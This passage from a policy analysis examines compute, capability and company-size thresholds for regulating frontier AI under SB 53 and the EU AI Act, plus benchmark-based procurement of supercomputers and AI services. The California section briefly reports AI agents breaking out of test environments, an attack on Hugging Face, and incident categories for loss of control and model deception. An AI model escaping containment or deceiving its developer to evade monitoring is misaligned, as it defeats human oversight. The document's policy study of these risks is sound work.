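Reporting a range avoids false precision, but a regulator still has to decide whether a threshold has been passed. METR's broader estimate of Anthropic's speedup is about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so it could not settle whether the company had passed a threshold of 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which METR's Ajeya Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's safety policy. Someone who gave more weight to the bottom of the range could disagree.

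California will need more people who can evaluate AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Senate Bill 53 relies on developers to provide evidence about their models and on government bodies to verify it. The paper recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### How far would the errors move a legal classification?

Errors in compute and capability are easier to compare when converted to months of progress. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Based on the horizons Lee gives, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled about every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, or every 3.4 months starting from o1. The table uses these rates to convert each disagreement into months.

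| Disagreement | Highest figure divided by lowest | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B's compute, from its design or its chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation | 1.16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3's compute, from its design or from chip-hours with the 8-bit peak and 50 percent utilisation | 3 | 10 |
| An outsider's estimate for an undisclosed training run | 5.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, interval under the standard rule | 8 | 10 to 14 |
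| Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, interval | 13 | 12 to 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, with cheating as failure or success | At least 24 | At least 15 to 21 |

Two honest people with a developer's full records would rarely disagree about a compute classification unless the model was close to the threshold. They could disagree about a capability classification even for a model much further from the threshold. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would fall below a 16-hour threshold if cheating counted as failure, and above it under either of the other rules. Without the records, compute loses most of its advantage, because an outsider's estimate of the compute used in a training run can be as uncertain as a time horizon.

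As training methods improve, a dangerous model can fall below a fixed compute threshold even when its training compute is measured accurately. Capability tests don't become outdated in this way, because a model that can carry out an attack will pass the same test however little compute went into training it.

Some capability classifications are also much less sensitive to measurement error than a time horizon is. Both Astra models took over the target account on AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run. A threshold based on completing that attack would have covered both models, and disputes about scoring rules or task length would not have changed the result. The range may still have been easier than a real network, which testers can investigate by restoring the missing defences and rerunning the attack.

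## How to set a threshold from imperfect measures

Training compute, capability tests and company size each misclassify some models, but they don't all misclassify the same ones, so a law that combines them can classify models more accurately than one that relies on a single measure. Lawmakers have to choose how many thresholds to set, whether duties apply when a developer crosses any one of them or only when it crosses all of them, how to treat models close to a threshold, and who may change the thresholds later.

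### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a regulator can choose among three rules for deciding which models to test.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Share of dangerous models caught | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 30 | 90% | 23% |
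| Over 10^25 FLOP and a large developer | 8 | 10 | 80% | 44% |

The best rule depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with testing a harmless one. Suppose one miss is as bad as M needless tests. The first rule misses five dangerous models and flags five harmless ones, so its total harm is equal to 5M + 5 needless tests. The total is M + 30 for the second rule and 2M + 10 for the third. When M is 10, the totals are 55, 40 and 30, so the third rule is best. When M is 50, they are 255, 80 and 110, so the second rule is best.

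The regulator could also test nothing, which costs 10M, or test all 100 models, which costs 90.

| Cost of a miss, in needless tests | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Test nothing |
| 1 to 1.7 | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| 1.7 to 20 | Over 10^25 FLOP and a large developer |
| 20 to 60 | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| Above 60 | Test every model |

The change at 20 happens because dropping the size test catches one more dangerous model but adds 20 needless tests.

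Suppose a needless test costs $2 million, and testing a dangerous model would reduce the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. Missing a dangerous model then has an expected cost of $10 million, the same as five needless tests, and the regulator should keep the size test. If testing reduced the chance by ten points, a miss would cost as much as 50 needless tests, and the regulator should drop the size test. Two people who agree on every count in the first table could therefore prefer different rules if they disagree about how much testing reduces the risk.

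A real regulator would not know all the counts either. If it tests only flagged models, it learns how many of those are harmless but not how many dangerous models it missed. It could estimate that number by testing a random sample of the unflagged models. Under the 10^26 rule, 5 of the 90 unflagged models are dangerous, so a random sample of 20 would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of them. None of the three state laws provides for such sampling.

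In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. They present California's Senate Bill 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. That choice also limits what the state can learn, because the law produces little evidence about companies it does not cover.

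### Joining measures with "and" or "or"

Adding a test with "and" can only reduce the number of models a rule covers, while adding one with "or" can only increase it. In the example, requiring that the developer be large removed 20 harmless models and one dangerous one from the rule's coverage.

Joining the tests with "and" rather than "or" also makes the rule easier to avoid, because a developer has to stay below only one threshold instead of all of them. An underestimate on one measure can wrongly exempt a developer from an "and" rule, and an overestimate on one measure can wrongly bring it under an "or" rule. "Or" is therefore better when failing to cover a developer would be very harmful and the duty is light, and "and" is better when the duty is heavy.

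A rule can combine compute with developer size. Anthropic's framework, for example, requires a model above 10^25 FLOP and either high AI revenue or high research spending. In the invented example, the regulator could cover large developers' models above 10^25 FLOP and anyone's model above 10^26. Suppose only two models from small developers are above 10^26, the dangerous model that the size test excluded and a harmless one. The combined rule would then catch 9 dangerous models and flag 11 harmless ones, while the 10^25 rule alone catches the same 9 but flags 30 harmless ones. To work this out, the regulator needs to know how the measures overlap, which the totals for each rule do not show.

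Before the legislature chose compute and revenue for Senate Bill 53, California's own experts had favoured a broader combination of measures. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* explains that their June 2025 report proposed considering capabilities, the number of commercial users and the level of risk, with thresholds that the state could update.

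### Using a filter before a test

A law can also use several thresholds to impose duties in stages. Developers of models above a low threshold might only have to notify the regulator, with heavier duties if the models do worryingly well on tests. Another threshold can cover modified models. Pistillo and colleagues note that California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

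When a compute filter comes before a capability test, the regulator identifies a dangerous model only if both catch it. In the example, the 10^25 filter catches 90 percent of dangerous models. If the test then detects 60 percent of those, the regulator identifies 54 percent of all dangerous models. Improving the test to detect 95 percent would raise that share to 86 percent. With the 10^26 filter, however, the improved test would identify only 48 percent, because half of the dangerous models would never be tested.

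### Margins for error

If a regulator wants to be notified of every model above a certain level of compute, it has to set the notification threshold below that level to allow for errors. The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin in compute estimates, so it would have to require notification at an estimate of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to be sure of catching every model above 10^25 FLOP. Some providers whose models had used only 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP would then have to notify as well.

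Capability measures need much wider margins. For example, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon extends well above and below a 16-hour threshold, so a law would have to specify whether the threshold applies to the central estimate or to one of the bounds.

Using the upper bound makes sense when crossing the threshold only leads to more testing, since uncertainty is a good reason to test. It also gives developers an incentive to help make the measurement more precise. Under a rule based on the lower bound, a developer could benefit from a short or poorly designed evaluation that left a wide interval.

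### The EU procedure

Under the AI Act, passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can make exceptions in both directions.

Under Article 52, the provider can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks, but it must substantiate this argument. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, it rejects it and the model keeps its classification.

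**Designation.** The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training dataset
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
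- the results of capability tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it
- the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't specify weights for the criteria. This lets the Commission respond to an unusual model but makes its decision harder for a provider to predict. Six months after a designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider it if the provider has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

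The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks or update the criteria in Annex XIII.

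The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold by 27 July 2026. It is unclear whether any provider has successfully rebutted the presumption, or whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. But a list of names alone would not show which models the Commission had designated or which had left the category after a rebuttal.

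In the invented example, if the Commission decided every case correctly, it would exempt all 30 harmless models above 10^25 FLOP and designate the one dangerous model below it. Real decisions would be less accurate. Providers of dangerous models also have an incentive to contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it knows about the model.

### California's annual review

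California's thresholds are harder to change. Under Senate Bill 53, the Department of Technology reviews them each year but can only recommend changes, and making those changes takes a new law. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have let a state agency update the bill's definition of a covered model by regulation, with a board's approval.

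The text that the California Legislature passed sets a different aim for reviewing each definition. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with a federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted 10^26, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, the department would have a reason to keep that figure.

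If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, as the company claims, the current definition misses frontier models it was meant to cover. The department would then have good reason to recommend a lower threshold or an additional capability test.

The review is less suited to models that fall behind the frontier as others improve but remain just as dangerous. According to the law's findings, models behind the frontier or from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need additional legislation.

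Delay also makes a threshold less accurate. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. If the department recommends the right compute threshold in January 2027, and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third over the following year, the threshold would take effect at three times the right level. At the same rate, a new EU figure would be 1.3 to 1.7 times the right level after the three to six months allowed for objections.

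California has faster options. An urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

Lawmakers could also write a schedule of falling thresholds into the statute. That would avoid a vote on every change, but any error in the assumed rate would compound each year. After three years, a threshold that fell sixfold a year would be one-eighth as high as one that fell threefold a year.

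### California's November report

In November, California published a separate set of recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which has no legal force. The Government Operations Agency prepared the report with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts as a result of the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

The order followed the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish claims that the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. This may be true, because developers only have to report incidents involving frontier models and OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, but the threshold is not the only obstacle to regulation.

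A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which Senate Bill 53 defines as one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

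A break-in that injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage would probably not meet any of the first three definitions, however much compute the model took to train. It might meet the fourth, depending on whether the model had deceived its developer and what the test was designed to elicit. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not guarantee that developers had to report such a break-in.

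The governor's office also focused on the definition of an incident. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order called for recommendations to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the gap to the high bar for reportable incidents.

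According to Wiblin, the resulting report recommends that companies report any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. CalMatters adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither its list of recommendations nor the governor's summary mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold.

Lawmakers could close the remaining gap without changing the threshold by requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their models. Senate Bill 53 encourages but does not require such reports for models below 10^26 operations. Its whistleblower provisions already protect certain employees of frontier developers who report dangers from any foundation model, including those below the threshold.

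The report's other recommendations would rely on several different triggers:

- The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would check compliance during training, development and deployment.
- Officials could order an immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime.
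- Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing between uses, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research.

The shutdown power needs no numerical threshold because officials would act on evidence of a particular danger. The cap would require a definition of AI research because, Wiblin warns, companies could otherwise relabel that work. Dean and Larsen's proposal for computing accounts has the same problem.

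It is less clear which companies the minimum standards would cover. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "all AI companies", while Wiblin refers to every large frontier AI company. If lawmakers reused the current definition of a large frontier developer, a company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations would also be exempt from the new standards.

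Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has supported standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin notes that he did not mention the cap.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

A threshold that triggers an independent test is much less useful if the developer can choose a lenient evaluator. In September, California passed two laws on AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or having an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. But the laws do not require AI developers to be audited.

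Under these rules, auditors still have an interest in being hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The November report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Companies would apparently still pay for the audits, because the report also proposes a surcharge on their audit fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned computing cluster.

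There is good evidence from pollution auditing that such changes can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution.

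The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than evaluations of frontier models. California could copy the central fund by collecting fees from developers and paying the auditors itself. It could also hire a second team to repeat some of the tests.

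## Using the measures to buy computers and AI services

A government that buys computing can choose its own tests and refuse to pay until the product passes them. Regulators rarely have that power. A test that suits a computer may not suit an AI service, because the model behind the service can change from month to month and the buyer has to judge whether its answers are right. A computer changes little over its life, and the buyer mainly needs to know how fast it is.

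### Sustained system performance

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which serves scientists funded by the US Department of Energy, developed a measure called sustained system performance (SSP) to compare bids. NERSC (2013) defines it in the rules for one of its tenders:

SSP = N × (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k)

N is the number of nodes, the separate units that make up the machine. Each P is the speed per node on one of k real applications, so the part in brackets is the geometric mean of those speeds.

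Bidders report only how long each application took and how many nodes it used. NERSC sets the number of operations in advance by running the application on a machine it already owns. If that number is 1.2 × 10^18 and 300 nodes finish in 1,000 seconds, the speed is 4 teraflop/s per node (one teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). Because the number is fixed, a machine that performs extra operations to reach the same answer doesn't get a higher calculated speed for doing so.

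Here is an invented tender with two machines at the same price.

| | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Peak of the whole machine | 400 petaflop/s | 300 petaflop/s |
| AI training, per node | 200 teraflop/s | 96 teraflop/s |
| Climate simulation, per node | 4 teraflop/s | 6 teraflop/s |
| Telescope data, per node | 10 teraflop/s | 24 teraflop/s |
| Geometric mean, per node | 20 teraflop/s | 24 teraflop/s |
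| SSP | 20 petaflop/s | 28.8 petaflop/s |

X has a peak one-third higher, but Y wins the tender with an SSP 44 percent higher.

The choice of mean decides the result. With an ordinary average, X would win by 71 petaflop/s to 50, because AI training runs so much faster than the other two applications that it dominates the average. With the geometric mean, doubling the speed of any one of the three applications raises the score by 26 percent. Kramer, Shalf and Strohmaier's *The Sustained System Performance (SSP) Benchmark* reports that the geometric mean balanced the applications better than the other means NERSC had tried, and was a better predictor.

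Equal weights suit a centre that cares equally about all three applications. If AI training had more than about 60 percent of the weight, and the other two shared the rest equally, X would rank first. The buyer therefore has to know its workload before choosing a machine. *A Metric for Evaluating Supercomputer Performance in the Era of Extreme Heterogeneity* notes that computing centres have no agreed way to reduce a machine to one number. This is harder when a machine has several kinds of node and some applications run on only one of them.

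### Counting late delivery

Because a fast machine that arrives late does no work until then, NERSC adds up SSP over a fixed period, usually three years, and divides the total by the cost. Kramer's *Sustained System Performance for HPC Systems* gives simplified figures for three systems that resemble real bids. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those figures using the geometric mean.

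| System | Delivery | Cost | SSP when complete | Total over 36 months | Total per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 9 months | $59 million | 5.0 teraflop/s | 11.2 teraflop/s-years | 1.9 |
| 2 | Immediate | $68 million | 4.9 teraflop/s | 14.6 teraflop/s-years | 2.2 |
| 3 | A quarter immediately, the rest after 6 months | $57 million | 7.0 teraflop/s | 18.2 teraflop/s-years | 3.2 |

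System 1 has the fastest processors and comes last. If the supplier could deliver it immediately, it would offer better value than System 2.

NERSC also puts the total in the contract. According to Kramer and colleagues, the supplier promises a certain amount of SSP over the machine's life and has some freedom in how to provide it. A supplier that delivers late can make up the difference with more nodes or a faster upgrade.

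### How bidders tune for the tests

Bidders know which applications count, so they rewrite them to run faster on their own hardware. NERSC's 2013 rules encouraged this within limits. Bidders could not replace an application's basic algorithms or shrink the problem, and they had to get correct answers and document every change fully. They also had to make their improvements available to NERSC's users, so that some of the tuning would benefit real work.

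Many tenders now ask for untuned results as well. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Benchmark Overview* separates "baseline" runs, which generally leave the code unchanged, from "optimized" runs, which allow aggressive changes. If the gap between the two is large, the buyer's scientists may have to rewrite their programs to get the advertised speed.

Some loopholes come from the scoring rules. Three of the applications in the 2013 tender repeat a calculation until the answer settles, and the number of repetitions could depend on how the bidder divided up the work. NERSC therefore scored the speed of each repetition. This removed an artificial gain, but a machine that needed twice as many repetitions would get the same score even though its users would wait twice as long.

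NERSC and other US laboratories have since moved to a related measure, system improvement, which compares a new machine with an older reference machine. A bidder could inflate it by running programs on very few nodes. If a program takes one hour on 100 nodes and eight hours on 10, the 10-node run uses 80 node-hours instead of 100. The machine then looks 25 percent more productive, but the scientist waits eight times as long. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) prevents this by requiring each application to run at least as fast as on the reference machine.

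Tests also become less useful as manufacturers design hardware for them. Linpack, for example, now mostly tracks peak speed. Kramer and colleagues report that only three of the eight tests in another well-known suite still distinguished between systems after five to seven years. Buyers therefore have to keep replacing the applications they use as tests. Storage tests have the same problem. Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputer storage, advises against putting the popular IO500 score in tenders because it combines two kinds of measurement in a way that is easy to game.

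### Acceptance tests and availability

Bidders often have to estimate their scores because the machine they are offering does not exist yet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) says it plans to judge bids mainly on single-node tests and run the larger tests at acceptance. With an acceptance test, payment depends on the machine reaching the estimated scores.

The tender for NERSC's next machine, published by NERSC (2024), includes a sample acceptance plan. The supplier first tests the machine at its factory, including 72 hours under constant load. After installation, the plan has several more stages:

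- The supplier shows that the machine's basic functions work, and starts it twice from a complete power-off.
- The two sides deliberately cause faults while applications are running, and check whether the machine recovers without losing data.
- They run each application at least five times. Every answer has to be correct and every result has to meet the promised speed.
- Real users work on the machine for 30 consecutive days, during which it must meet the agreed availability.

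The 30 days can fall anywhere in a test period of about 60, so a supplier could have a bad first month and still pass. The supplier may not make upgrades in the last seven days, so it cannot pass with a fix that nobody has had time to test.

Availability depends on what counts as an outage. NERSC treats the whole machine as down if fewer than 99 percent of its compute nodes are available, or if users cannot reach all their files. To calculate availability, it subtracts all outages from the total time and divides the result by the total time minus scheduled outages. In a 720-hour month with 12 hours of planned maintenance and 20 hours of failures, availability is 688/708, or 97 percent.

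A machine can be available most of the time and still fail too often for AI training. One that fails after every hour of work and restarts in five minutes is available 92 percent of the time, but a job that saves its progress every two hours would never finish on it. NERSC therefore also asks bidders for the average time between interruptions to a single job that uses the whole machine.

The benchmarks remain useful after acceptance. One machine at NERSC slowed by 5 percent every month until staff restarted it, a rate that would cut its speed by about a quarter in six months. Staff noticed only because they kept running the benchmarks. The 2024 tender requires the purchased machine to keep meeting its performance criteria throughout its life.

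### What current tenders specify

| Purchase | Performance that the buyer specifies | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| NERSC-10, United States | Ten times the performance of the current machine on a set of scientific workflows | Delivery planned for late 2026, acceptance for 2027 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Number of reference workloads over the machine's life, plus a 64-bit speed of 1 exaflop/s | In operation; 1 exaflop/s on Linpack in November 2025 |
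| EU AI gigafactories | Minimum number of advanced AI chips | Nothing yet; the call for bids is still open |

NERSC-10 is the clearest case of buying sustained performance. The workflows include climate analysis with AI, genome analysis and simulations of materials. The target is better performance on the applications, which a bidder could achieve with better memory and a peak below the "40 ExaFLOPS" in the headline of insideHPC's *NERSC RFP* (2023). That article, about an earlier draft of the tender, apparently multiplied the current machine's 4 exaflop/s of AI performance by ten. Bidders also had to accept a 20-megawatt power limit. All the requirements in the tender are formally targets, and NERSC planned to negotiate binding figures with the winner.

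JUPITER belongs to EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers. According to *Application-Driven Exascale* (2024), its buyers estimated how many reference workloads each proposed machine could complete over its life within the total cost of ownership. That total includes operating costs, so an efficient design leaves more money for hardware. JUPITER has met the 64-bit speed target on Linpack, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places it among the world's ten most powerful systems. Neither result shows whether it completes the reference workloads at the promised rate.

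The gigafactories are a much larger purchase, with up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven sites. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that each of the smaller projects must install at least as many of the most advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, and triple its capacity in a second phase. The larger projects must reach at least four times that level in their second phase. For their first phase, ITPro gives "up to twice as many", which probably means at least twice as many, since the figure is a minimum requirement.

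Chip counts are easy to verify, but one Nvidia B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100. The requirement for the most advanced processors reduces this difference but doesn't prevent slow networks or frequent failures.

EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy access time at the AI gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The amount of computing done in an hour on a chip varies, so the access contracts could instead set a price for completing a standard job, such as a specified amount of model training. Livermore's test suite already includes an MLPerf test that trains Llama 3.1 405B.

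The timetable has slipped several times. No consortium had bid by 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). This is weak evidence that consortia lack interest, because they have little reason to bid early. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that member states had asked for more time to organise financing and contracts. The latest deadline for the larger projects is 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The smaller projects now have until 4 February 2027.

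### What governments ask of AI suppliers

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. In memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, OMB told agencies to test proposed AI systems, as far as practicable, before choosing one, and to write contracts that let them keep monitoring performance. Contracts should also require suppliers to notify the agency before adding new AI features. OMB encouraged contracts that describe the result an agency wants and leave the method to the supplier, but it let each agency choose its own tests and pass marks.

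A second memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or its data (such as a model card), guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Model cards usually include test scores, but the supplier chooses most of the tests.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further on access. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Departments must test such a system before launch and monitor its results afterwards. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it, including earlier versions, when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case. It can also authorise outsiders to review the software. The right to access and test is hard to exercise on a model that runs only on the supplier's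 computers. If a claimant challenges a decision two years later, the supplier may have retired the model that made it, so the contract has to require the supplier to keep the old version.

### Price per token and price per accepted result

Suppliers usually charge for AI services by the token, but an agency needs finished work. An agency that uses AI to process benefit claims, for example, might spend $3 on staff time to check each answer and $30 to have a caseworker redo each wrong one.

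| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per claim | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Model cost per claim | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 95% |
| Checking, per claim | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Caseworkers, average per claim | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Total per finished claim | $9.10 | $4.70 |

Service B costs five times as much per token as Service A but about half as much per finished claim. If the staff missed one mistake in ten, and each missed mistake cost $500 to fix, the total per claim would be $18.50 for A and $7.05 for B. Service A would be the better choice for work that a computer can check for almost nothing and send back for another attempt, because an accepted result would cost about 13 cents from A and 21 cents from B if the attempts were independent.

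Prices are also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the slower rate, an agency that fixed its price for three years would be paying 25 times the market price after two years. A contract should therefore let the agency renegotiate or switch models. But the savings on a whole task may be much smaller. In the example, even free tokens would cut Service B's cost per claim by only 20 cents.

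A supplier paid per accepted result could concentrate on easy claims and return the hard ones, or argue about what counts as accepted. The customer-service company Intercom has charged 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolves, including those in which the customer leaves without asking for more help, though some of those customers may have given up. An agency can limit these problems by assigning the claims itself and having its own staff check a random sample.

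The sample has to be large enough for the decision. If a service gets 95 percent of 50 test claims right, its true accuracy could plausibly be about six points lower. With 400 claims, it could plausibly be about two points lower. The agency should keep the test claims secret and run them again whenever the supplier changes the model, as NERSC reruns its benchmarks after an upgrade.

### What a contract can make a supplier disclose

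A contract can require information that no law makes a developer give its customers. A public buyer could ask for:

- the model's training compute, with the counting rule and separate figures for reinforcement learning and synthetic data
- the conditions behind each advertised test score, including the harness, the token limit, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating
- results from an evaluator that the buyer chooses
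- notice of any change to the model, with new results on the buyer's own tests

Training compute would be the least useful of these measures for the purchase itself. Regulators and researchers could use the figure, but only if the contract let the agency share it with them.

Supercomputer buyers already get this level of detail. Under NERSC's sample plan, the supplier gives the buyer the code, scripts and output for every acceptance test, and these become the property of the University of California, which runs the centre. A supplier that knowingly makes false disclosures to a US agency to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

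US policy limits what agencies should require AI developers to disclose. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which M-26-04 implements, directs OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring disclosure of model weights or other sensitive technical data. A developer could argue that training compute counts as sensitive technical data, and Anthropic already treats its own as commercially sensitive.

A buyer's leverage also depends on how much the supplier needs the sale. NERSC is buying an expensive machine built for its needs, and bidders compete for the contract. A $10 million AI contract, by contrast, would be about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the rate the company expected for the second quarter of 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their assistants for $1. An agency paying that price cannot put much pressure on a supplier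 by withholding payment, but it can still threaten to take its future business elsewhere.

Agencies could gain bargaining power by buying together and using the same disclosure terms. The terms would still bind only developers that chose to sell to the agencies, and would normally cover only the models the agencies bought. A developer could therefore avoid disclosing information about its most capable model by keeping it for internal use and selling the government a weaker one. A reseller could sign the contract without knowing how much compute the developer used to train the model, or having any right to find out.
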